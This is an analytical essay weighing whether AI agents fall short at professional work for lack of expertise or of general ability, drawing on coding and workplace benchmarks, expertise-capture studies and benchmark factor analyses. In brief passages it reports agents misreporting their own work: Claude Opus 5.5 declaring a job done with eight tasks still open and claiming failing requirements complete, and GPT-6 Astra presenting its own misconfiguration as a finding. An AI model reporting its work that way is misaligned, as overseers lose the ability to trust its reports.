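GPT-5.5 fits the expertise argument well. It is a much stronger model than DeepSeek-V3.2 on most tests, but without the notes it did slightly worse, and with them it did far better. Qwen3.6-Plus doesn't fit, because it solved only two more tasks with the notes. On a second benchmark, fixing bugs in scientific software, the notes raised the share of bugs fixed only from 27.2% to 31.2%.

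Missing knowledge was also not the only reason for the low scores. Moving DeepSeek-V3.2 from OpenHands to SWE-agent, which searches and edits projects with different tools, let it pass nine more tasks, about half as many as the notes added. And when the researchers extracted the notes directly from the source code instead of from practice, the agent still passed 27.48% of the tasks. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't depend on practice, although *PRAXIS* argues that reading the code cannot recover this kind of knowledge.

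*PRAXIS* also describes the rules as existing only in developers' minds, which can't be quite right, since the system had only the project to learn them from. A careful programmer could have worked out the unstated rule by noticing the template in the code that handles questions and realising that the passages needed it too. An agent that misses such a rule may lack experience of the project, or it may reason too poorly to infer the rule.

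### Requirements held by colleagues

An agent also can't learn from code what its colleagues want the software to do next. Programmers usually find out by asking. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether agents can do the same. It places an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and gives it one of 101 assignments, each in a different real project.

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the agent starts with a handoff note of a little over 200 words. It can also consult a project board, documents, chat histories and earlier code changes. The remaining requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent has eight hours to collect them, resolve any contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a note on its work. The jobs are large, with reference solutions that add an average of nearly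 3,000 lines of code in 60 files.

According to *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* (Antipov, 2026), some of the company's documents describe plans it dropped long ago, and others contradict the chats. GPT-5.6 Terra plays the colleagues, who may know only some of the requirements, send the agent to someone else, or put off answering.

The researchers scored the agents with tests that fail on the original project and should pass once the new features work. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of them and GPT-6 Astra 62.9%. But an assignment counted as complete only if every test passed, including those for features that already worked. Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven of the 101 assignments and GPT-6 Astra eight. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

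### Why so few assignments were complete

Both figures can be true because an assignment fails if the agent misses a single requirement, just as a task on *CL-bench* failed if the model missed a single criterion. An agent with a 63% chance of meeting each of eight independent requirements would meet all eight only 2.5% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so an agent may complete a few easier assignments and miss many requirements on the rest. That would explain how the best models reached 7 or 8%.

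The same gap between partial and complete success appears in tests that don't hide the requirements. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark from the payments company Stripe, on which coding agents averaged 78.1% but passed every required check in only 29.4% of runs. So a low completion rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agents lacked knowledge.

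Xuan and colleagues tested the effect of missing knowledge by giving two models the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra's test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points to nearly 79%, and Seed Evolving's rose by a similar amount. The number of assignments each model completed did not change.

GPT-6 Astra had been failing about 37% of the tests, so giving it the full requirements removed a little over two fifths of its failures. Missing knowledge probably caused somewhat less than that share, because an agent that doesn't have to question colleagues also has more time to write code. If the eight requirements in the example were independent, raising the chance of meeting each from 63% to 79% would raise the completion rate from 2.5% to 15%. The actual rate stayed at 8%, so the remaining failures must have been spread over nearly all the unfinished assignments.

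The researchers' detailed analysis of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests how the other failures happened. They traced many failed tests to a specific requirement, and in 56% of those cases the agent had known the requirement but implemented it wrongly or not at all. In 49 runs, it stopped before finishing the assignment. In one project, it declared the work done while its own notes still listed eight unfinished tasks.

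On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible for that part of the work, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it often didn't follow up. Colleagues asked it to wait 450 times, and in 153 of those cases it never asked again. If an accountant asked about the $5,000 rule and was told that the finance director would reply after lunch, they would normally remember to check in the afternoon. The agent often had hours left in which it could have done the same.

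DeepSeek V4 Pro failed at an earlier step. It could ask colleagues for the requirements they held, but it typically sent them no messages and obtained only about 2% of those requirements.

Forgetting to follow up is hard to classify as either missing expertise or weak reasoning. Keeping track of open questions is a professional habit, and experienced project managers have procedures for it, but the models have surely read many descriptions of those procedures. Practice on long jobs with colleagues might help the models more than another document would.

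Agents also often fail to notice that their work is wrong. Of the 826 requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete, 255 failed their tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found a similar weakness when agents handled 20 requests in a row, each building on the code from earlier ones. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. Once verified, an agent's code was nearly as good a basis for further work as human code. The trouble came from unnoticed mistakes, and agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

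Strict scoring doesn't always produce low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates a nine-hour workday at a company with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a written handbook. An agent passes only if it completes every required job and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the 56 workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, although 13 of the 18 models passed less than 20%. The handbook may partly explain the better results, but the jobs also differ from those in *SWE-CoWork*, which did not test Claude Fable 5.2. Running *ORGWorld* without the handbook would show how much difference it makes.

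Both benchmarks also leave out the hardest kind of unwritten knowledge, which people can't state when asked. The simulated colleagues can state what they know if the agent asks properly, because the researchers gave it to them as text. Real colleagues may forget a requirement, or not realise they have one until they see the wrong result. *CoworkerBench* (2026), another test of this kind, warns that simulated colleagues may also be more cooperative or patient than real people. In a real company, agents might therefore obtain less than 64% of what they need to know.

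### Failures with nothing missing

Coding agents sometimes fail even when the project contains everything they need. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (April 2026) looked for such cases in 9,374 recorded attempts at SWE-bench Verified by 19 combinations of model and harness. All 19 failed on the same 55 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Twelve of those 55 needed a change of ten lines or fewer in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each of the twelve would take a programmer less than an hour.

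One of the 12 concerned Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting for display. When a user saved such a figure and opened it again, Matplotlib treated the doubled value as the original and doubled it again. The correct solution was three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display.

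The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten. The study attributes ten of the failures to poor architectural judgement, meaning the agent changed the wrong part of the program or misjudged how much to change. In another case the agent abandoned a correct solution. Only one failure came from a lack of specialist knowledge, about how the typesetting language TeX formats mathematics.

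If the expertise argument is right, there should have been more than one failure of that kind, but the classification isn't conclusive. Programmers learn where a change belongs by maintaining a project for years, so poor architectural judgement could itself be a lack of expertise. The 12 tasks also had about twice as many tests to pass as similarly small tasks that every agent solved, so they may have been harder than they looked.

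Newer models have solved some of these tasks. The study's best agent solved 79.2% of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98.2% in November, leaving about nine tasks unsolved, so it must have solved at least three of the 12, and about 46 of the 55. The improvement may partly come from training on the published solutions.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* also compared the effects of the model and the harness. Changing the model within SWE-agent changed the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Changing the harness changed it by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Two agents with the same recent model but different harnesses had the same result on 85 to 93% of tasks, compared with 47 to 88% for two agents with the same harness but different models.

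These results suggest that the problem lies in the model, but they don't show whether the better models had more expertise or more general ability. The comparison also used well-known Python projects, whose conventions the models had probably seen in training. On the less familiar projects in KoCo-Bench, changing the harness still made a noticeable difference.

*Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, October 2026) ruled out missing project knowledge as a cause of failure by testing language models and agents on small artificial programs with no history. The 6,840 generated tasks included deleting unused functions and passing a new value through a chain of functions. Language models without tools did worse as the tasks grew. Agents stayed close to perfect on most tasks because they could search the code with commands or write a short script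 to make the changes.

They then designed a task that was harder to automate. An agent receives two classes, or self-contained blocks of code, that do nearly the same calculations. It has to move everything they share into a third class and leave only the real differences behind. The shared code is written differently in each class. For example, one may contain 3a + b where the other has b + a + a + a, with different variable names. A few other differences do change the calculation, such as a plus sign in one class that is a minus in the other.

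The agents' accuracy fell sharply as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200. They spent far more effort reading and analysing the code, but still did little editing. In over 90% of cases the finished program still behaved correctly, so the usual mistake was to leave shared lines where they were because the agent hadn't recognised them as equivalent. Using the same variable names in both classes helped more than removing any other kind of variation, which suggests that the agents relied heavily on names to decide what code does.

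The agent had both classes in front of it and a worked example in its instructions, so no convention or colleague's knowledge could have helped with this task. The result is good evidence that coding agents also have trouble understanding code itself. How often this matters in practice is less clear. When Balepur and colleagues examined attempts at SWE-bench Verified, the number of reading and analysis steps predicted failure best among the measures they tried, slightly better than the number of lines edited. But the correlation was only 0.20 in size, accounting for about 4% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded. The tests on artificial programs also used agents from mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the programs lacked the comments and meaningful names that help people and agents understand real code.

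## How people's expertise reaches agents

An accountant who knows the company's $5,000 expense rule can write it in a Skill or mention it when giving an agent a job. The agent may also note the rule when someone corrects its work. A model developer may pay accountants to write training tasks, or the employer may record accountants at work. All of these depend on the accountant being able and willing to pass the rule on.

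### What users supply while directing an agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change.

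A language model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notice the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

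A language model also judged whether each session had achieved what the user wanted. A success counted as verified only if the transcript contained at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. In the table, sessions that "hit trouble" are those with strong evidence of a problem, such as an error or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
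|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery. Working in software mattered less. In sessions that changed code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. They reached at least partial success 89% of the time, compared with 88% for everyone else.

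This is roughly what we would expect if the expertise argument is right. The agent already has programming expertise, so it matters little whether the user has it too, but the user still has to supply knowledge of the problem.

The study can't show that users' expertise caused the better results, because experts may choose different tasks. Anthropic partly addressed this by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad type of occupation, but experts could still be better at picking jobs that an agent can do. They don't seem to have simply picked easy ones, since the work in sessions where experts hit trouble was worth about twice as much as the work in sessions where novices did.

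A more serious problem is that the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and passing tests also provide the hard evidence required for a verified success. Some of the gap between 15% and 33% could therefore come from experts asking for more checks. Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupation, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because they are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for. The gap in partial success doesn't depend on hard evidence, but a model still judged those sessions from the same transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the work afterward.

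A cleaner test would randomly assign the same tasks to novices and experts, and give some of the novices a short brief written by an expert. If the brief closed most of the gap between the two groups, what the novices lacked would be information that people can write down.

Supplying expertise this way takes the user little extra time, because it is part of giving instructions. A typical session has about four turns, and an expert's prompt sets off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. But the agent gets only what the user thinks to mention. An accountant who has dealt with an awkward subsidiary for years may not think to mention that it needs different treatment until the agent gets it wrong. The correction is also lost when the session ends unless someone saves it.

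### What professionals write for training

Model developers also buy expertise in bulk. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages over $130 per contractor, and would total nearly $1.5 billion in a year.

Professionals in a field write tasks, model answers and rubrics. Developers can fine-tune a model on the answers. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points, and makes reinforcement learning possible for work that has no automatic test.

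Suppose an accountant writes a task about the $12,000 insurance payment, along with a rubric worth ten points. The model attempts the task four times. A second language model, acting as judge, decides which criteria each attempt meets.

| Criterion | Points | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C | Attempt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges $3,000 to this year | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records $9,000 as a prepaid expense | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
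| Finds the other invoices that run past the year end | 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Explains the entry clearly | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The reward is the number of points earned divided by ten. In one common method, the training program subtracts the average reward, here 0.6, from each attempt's reward. That leaves +0.2 for attempt A, −0.1 for B, +0.4 for C and −0.5 for D. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices it made in A and C become more likely and those in B and D less likely, with larger adjustments for larger differences. After many thousands of such tasks, the model should look for other invoices more often, even when nobody asks it to.

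The model normally doesn't see the rubric during its attempts, so it learns a rule only if an attempt happens to follow it. If none of the four attempts had looked for other invoices, they would all have scored the same on that criterion, and the model would have learned nothing from it. An example of a good answer would help more in that case because it shows the missing step.

A rubric also rewards only what its author listed. Training models on the original APEX-Agents check, which looked only for the right fact, would have taught them to hedge. Tacit knowledge is hard to include too, because a judge can't apply a criterion like "the insurance figure feels too low" without knowing what the accountant is reacting to.

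Contractors also generally can't hand over their employers' confidential files, so they invent a company or disguise a real one. Most of what they can legitimately share is the general practice of their profession. A model trained this way may become very good at accounting for prepaid expenses without learning a particular firm's $5,000 rule.

Expert time is expensive, but a developer can use an expert's rubric to score thousands of attempts, and everyone who uses the model benefits. Paying experts is therefore a good way to teach a model what most accountants know, but not what only three people in one finance department know.

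### What employers record

An employer who wants to capture local knowledge can record people while they work. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to collect training data for agents. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work programs and took occasional screenshots, according to Geo.tv's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters story based on internal memos. TechSpot reports that the software covered more than 200 apps and websites.

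LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that "our models need real examples of how people actually use [computers]", such as clicking buttons and using dropdown menus. The aim was therefore mainly to make agents better at using on-screen controls, not to teach them a profession.

Clicks and keystrokes capture only a small part of professional work. When a clerk changes an invoice from $1,860 to $1,680, the recording shows which box they clicked and what they typed. A screenshot may also show the right figure if the supplier's document was open. The recording doesn't show that the clerk phoned the supplier first, or why they trusted the document over the order. A decision to change nothing leaves even less evidence. If an accountant studies an insurance figure for a minute and decides it is fine, the recording looks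 the same as if they had left their desk.

A recording can capture far more of people's expertise when they do the work itself in words. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that learned from the conversations of a company's most successful customer-support workers. In a study of more than 5,000 support workers, those given access to the assistant became 15% more productive on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The assistant had evidently passed on the best workers' habits without anyone writing them down.

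This is some of the best evidence that AI can pick up tacit knowledge from examples. But the assistant advised people rather than doing their jobs itself. Customer support also suits the method unusually well because the transcript contains nearly everything that happened, similar problems come up thousands of times, and the company can measure who handles them best. The negotiation between the software supplier and the hospital has none of these advantages, and recording the lawyers' keystrokes would show little of their reasoning.

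Recording employees costs little per hour of work because they are doing their jobs anyway, but they may resent it. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes Meta workers as on edge about the monitoring and a new round of layoffs. By early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition, and Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). On 22 June, Meta paused the programme because sensitive data had become visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described it as suspended in mid-September.

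Many other employers already hold data of this kind. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of US firms said they monitored workers in some way and 75% said they collected data by doing so. Of the firms that collected data, 90% gave workers no way to opt out. Most of these firms started monitoring to supervise people, so the data may be poor material for training agents.

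### What agents remember from one job to the next

In November 2025, Zhang complained that agents don't learn over time. Memory has since partly addressed this problem. A harness can save decisions, preferences and summaries of earlier sessions as text, then add the relevant ones to the prompt for a later job. If an accountant tells the agent in December that one subsidiary's small payments are an exception, the agent can make a note and follow it in January.

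This is the cheapest way to keep local knowledge, because the accountant only has to correct the agent once. It works well for facts and preferences that someone has stated clearly. It works less well when the agent has to infer a rule from a correction. Suppose the accountant moves a subsidiary's $3,200 licence from expenses to prepaid expenses and gives no reason. The agent could write any of these notes:

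- Treat this licence as a prepaid expense.
- Treat all licences as prepaid expenses.
- Ignore the $5,000 rule for this subsidiary.
- Ignore the $5,000 rule for payments over $3,000.

All four fit the correction. A new employee would have the same difficulty, but might remember hearing about the auditors' objection or ask someone. An agent that picks the wrong note and has no verifier to correct it will repeat the mistake every month, much as agents repeated errors in the Skills they had written for themselves.

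The agent must also find the right note when it needs it and notice when a note is out of date, and both get harder as notes accumulate. Notes also don't give an agent the kind of skill a person develops through practice. An accountant who has closed the books 60 times sees at a glance which payments look odd, while an agent with notes from 60 closings has more to read but still uses the same model.

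Changing the model itself means training it on what happened during the job. Ekelhart and colleagues describe how this might work when a support worker replaces an assistant's bad reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship.

1. The company's system logs the bad reply and the worker's corrected version.
2. A quality team approves the correction as an example, which the assistant can look up in similar cases.
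3. The company pairs the two replies as training data, showing which one is better.
4. It uses many such pairs to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how the model behaves.
5. It builds the adapter into the next version of the assistant.

The correction is still text that someone can read, edit or delete at the second step, but after the fourth it is a tiny change spread over many numbers. The company can delete the whole adapter, but it can't isolate one worker's contribution. Retraining a model from scratch without that contribution is expensive. Approximate methods for making a model forget can damage its other abilities, and it is hard to verify that they worked.

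This is one reason developers don't simply let a model learn continuously from its users. If the company raises its threshold from $5,000 to $10,000, someone can change a note in seconds, but nobody can reliably find and edit the old figure in the model's parameters. Training on new material can also make a model worse at things it already did well, and a single correction is very little to learn from. The same model may also serve thousands of companies with different rules. If it learned from all of them, it might apply one company's rule to another, or reveal it.

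For now, agents mostly keep local knowledge as text and get lasting skill from the developer's next round of training. Neither method works for knowledge that is too local for a developer to train on and too tacit to write down.

### How much is still unwritten

Haldar claims that most of the knowledge needed outside programming is unwritten, but gives no figures. Cullen and colleagues provide some from an online survey of 1,039 employed Americans. Large majorities said they had "some" or "a lot" of expertise that their firm's documents and training materials didn't contain, including over 80% for dealing with clients and for managing projects.

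The survey doesn't establish Haldar's claim. People may overrate how special their knowledge is, and something missing from a firm's manual may still be in a textbook that the model was trained on. The workers also weren't asked whether they could explain what they knew. An interviewer might draw some of it out in an hour, but some may be impossible to put into words, like how Polanyi's cyclist keeps his balance. Still, the answers suggest that an agent with every document a company owns would lack much of the knowledge its employees use.

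### Why workers withhold expertise

Even when people can explain what they know, they may have good reasons not to. Cullen and colleagues use a two-period economic model to explain these reasons. In the first period, workers decide how much of their knowledge to reveal, and the firm trains an AI system on what they share. In the second, the workers bargain over pay again, but the firm can now use the AI instead if they leave.

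A simplified version with one worker shows the problem. Let k be what the worker produces in the second period, a what the AI could produce without them, and b the worker's share of the difference. Then

pay = b × (k − a)

If k is 100 and b is one half, the worker earns 50 without AI. If they reveal everything and the AI can produce 60 alone, their pay falls to 20. If they hold back enough that it can produce only 30, their pay is 35. The firm can't write a contract that forces them to share everything, because it can't observe what they know.

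In the full model, withholding also lowers output in the first period and leaves the firm with a worse AI system. Under some conditions the firm ends up worse off than if the AI had never existed, so it could gain by promising not to train on its workers' data.

Workers seem to respond as the model predicts, at least in surveys. Cullen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch either a video explaining that employers can train AI on records of people's work or a similar video that left this out. A later version of the paper, from March 2026, reports a test in which participants could earn a $10 bonus by letting an AI developer use the survey answers they had already given. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*.

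Giving up $10 is better evidence than a stated opinion, but it differs from hiding a procedure from an employer. Many participants earned extra income by answering surveys, so an AI that answers surveys would compete with them directly. An accountant deciding whether to explain the $5,000 rule might feel less threatened, or might worry more about annoying the finance director.

Some workers say they withhold knowledge. The consultancy Adaptavist surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. More than a third said they were hoarding expertise because they feared AI would replace them, and nearly 40% were reluctant to train colleagues, according to ACS's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace*. The answers are self-reported and don't show how much workers held back or whether it mattered.

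In *Creating AI Coworkers*, an experiment listed in a social science registry, employees build an AI coworker and supply its knowledge. The experimenters expect career concerns to make employees contribute less to it, and will test whether rewarding them for its performance offsets this.

Programming largely avoided this problem because programmers published most of the code on GitHub to share it with each other, years before anyone could use it to train a coding agent. By contrast, when an agent developer or employer asks an accountant for expertise in 2026, the accountant knows it will be used to train an agent. If agent developers had needed programmers' informed permission from the start, coding agents might have had much less to learn from.

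### Sharing with people and sharing with AI

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 61 professionals were asked to make decisions about their own work. The participants were full-time managers, salespeople, marketers and human resources staff, and each worked on a simulated problem from their field. A salesperson, for example, had to handle a customer who wanted a larger discount than the salesperson was allowed to approve.

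Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then discussed it with two simulated coworkers. A language model turned their answers and the discussion into a draft Skill, which the participants could correct. They then decided whether to let their company add it to a shared collection. Half had been told that human professionals would use the collection, and half that AI systems would.

In the human group, 30 of 31 participants agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of 30 in the AI group (76.7%). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but if one more person in the AI group had agreed, the p-value would have been 0.053, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

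The two groups also gave different reasons. About half of the human group mentioned helping others, compared with about a quarter of the AI group. Five people in the AI group and one in the human group worried about being replaced. Both groups were about equally concerned that someone would apply their advice out of context. Several people in the AI group doubted that a machine could use the advice sensibly even with the context.

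Among those who agreed to share with AI, 87% released their written reasoning but only 65% released their conversations with coworkers. The human group showed a similar pattern. The numbers are too small to be sure of the difference, but it would matter because people often mention exceptions and personal circumstances in conversation that they would leave out of a formal document.

Refusals could be more or less common in real workplaces. The participants were paid for the study and had no job at risk, which probably made them more generous. But they were also free to refuse, which an employer may not allow. Song and colleagues also point out that they told participants only that "AI systems" would use the material, so people may have imagined anything from a search tool to a replacement.

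Three quarters still agreed, so reluctance alone wouldn't stop companies from collecting a lot of expertise. But it could keep them from getting some of the most valuable expertise if the people with the rarest knowledge have the most to lose by sharing it, which the experiment didn't test.

Participants in the AI group said they would be more willing to share if they got credit and could later correct, restrict or withdraw what they had shared. Both conditions mattered more to them than to the human group. A company can fairly easily let people withdraw expertise stored in a Skill or a note, provided it has recorded who contributed what and where the copies are. Once it has trained a model on the material, it can no longer honestly promise to remove one person's knowledge.

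## The case that general ability is the bottleneck after all

An accountant's refusal to share what they know would matter much less if a better model could do the work without that knowledge. In 2026, new general-purpose models improved quickly at law, consulting, finance and freelance work, even though users had added no Skills for these fields. If agents had mainly lacked expertise, it isn't obvious how the new models acquired it.

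### What raised the professional scores

The best score on APEX-Agents more than tripled between January and November, and Mercor's changes to the test probably explain only part of that. The Decoder reports that agents in the newer Remote Labor Index runs had a better harness, which also let them operate graphical programs directly. The harness is unlikely to explain the whole rise in scores, though, because Claude Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests (Import AI, 2026).

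We would expect these results if general ability were the bottleneck. But a new model may reason better than the old one, and it may also have practised more professional tasks.

Models certainly had a lot of practice. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for models, including ones that teach them to write financial models in Excel. He also quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that benchmark scores have improved partly because doctors, PhDs and other experts were paid billions of dollars to write questions and sample answers. The tasks in APEX-Agents are probably similar to this material.

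Other evidence favours general improvements. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came entirely from later training. Pretraining, which produces the base model, supplies most of the text a model learns from. If this is right, these models improved a great deal without training on much new text. This evidence doesn't show how much of the later training was on professional tasks.

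Patel pointed out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) that developers first worked out their reasoning methods on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that these methods now help in many other fields. Patel also described a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which they could do without knowing any law or accounting.

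This is good evidence that general methods improve pretraining. But it doesn't cover the expert-written tasks that developers use afterwards, and a general training method can still need separate practice material for each field. The same reinforcement learning program could train a model on contracts or on audits, but practice on contracts might not make the model better at audits.

### Tests that would separate ability from practice

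One test would be to choose a profession that no developer had trained a model for, such as inspecting ships for insurers, and see whether new models improved at it as fast as at accounting. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* proposes something similar, finding a benchmark for an unusual ability and checking whether scores on it follow models' general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias any collection of well-known ones.

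Claude Opus 5.5 kept most of its score on private tasks that Mercor wrote in the style of GDPval, so most of its ability carried over to work it hadn't seen. But developers know the GDPval format well, so the new tasks are a better test of whether a model memorised answers than of whether skill in one profession helps with another.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. All their submissions would still have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had handed them in.

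The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. On a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch AI's charts. It had fairly complete information about the house style, so it more likely couldn't learn from the examples or couldn't see that its own chart was crowded. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on models' answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher might have recognised the empty answers as a sign that the limit was too low, but careful reasoning should also have led Astra to suspect this.

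In February, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. That result doesn't show how much the models had improved by October, because they could meet 65% of the criteria and still fail every task. The clearest sign of progress is a task that Hong and colleagues removed, which was to make a basic chart. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do this acceptably on its first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

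A laboratory could run a more direct experiment by training one copy of a model on legal tasks and another on the same number of accounting tasks, then testing both copies in both fields. If the copy trained in law improved almost as much at accounting as the copy trained in accounting, the training would have mostly raised general ability. If it hardly improved at accounting, the training would have mostly supplied expertise or practice in law.

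A reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests that practice in enough different environments could teach a model how to learn new tasks. If so, developers would have produced general ability by training on one profession after another, and it would make little sense to ask whether general ability or expertise had raised the scores.

### Whether scores in different fields move together

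In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor explained the pattern. Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

Epoch AI compared the rankings of the same models on about 15 benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean their rankings were unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. So a model that ranks highly in one field usually ranks highly in others.

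Principal component analysis reduces many scores to a few. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, called the first component. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With four benchmarks, unrelated scores would still give a share of 25%, while a correlation of 0.90 would give about 92%.

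*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this with one benchmark of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024. It fell to 80% for models from the middle of 2024, and to 64% for those released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length. For comparison, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores.

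The 64% figure rests on only four models, so the fall from 92% may not mean that models were becoming more specialised. Epoch AI's analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used many more benchmarks, and its first component captured about half the variation. The two results are closer than they look, because the first component's share falls as benchmarks are added. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be about 63% with four benchmarks and 51% with forty. Earlier studies disagreed about whether there was only one factor. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one found a single general factor, while another found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

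A strong common factor may partly reflect when the models came out. Here are invented scores for two old models and two new ones:

| Model | Released | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20% | 12% |
| B | 2023 | 24% | 8% |
| C | 2026 | 80% | 62% |
| D | 2026 | 84% | 58% |

In each year, the better coding model is worse at law. Yet coding and law scores have a correlation of 0.99 across all four models, because the newer models are better at both. Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores will correlate for this reason when the models span a wide range of release dates. Krakauer adds that the models learned from much of the same text.

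The example also shows why correlations can't explain the gap between coding and other work. All four models are worse at law than at coding, and the correlation would be just as high if every law score were 8 points lower. A high correlation means that models which improve at coding usually improve elsewhere too, but we can't learn from it what would bring the other fields up to the same level.

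The common factor may not even be general ability. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical summary of test scores from a single capacity that causes them. He cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a common factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. Psychologists separate people's ability to reason through new problems from their accumulated knowledge and skill. Ilić and Gignac thought the models' common factor was more like accumulated knowledge and skill, and better described as achievement than as intelligence. If so, it could consist largely of expertise in many fields.

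### What remains after removing the common factor

After removing the first component, Epoch AI found a smaller second one that was only borderline significant. Models at one end did well on agentic tests, such as operating a desktop computer, and poorly on vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models closest to that end were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, while the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness".

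It considered two explanations for why scores move together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Either world would produce a large first component.

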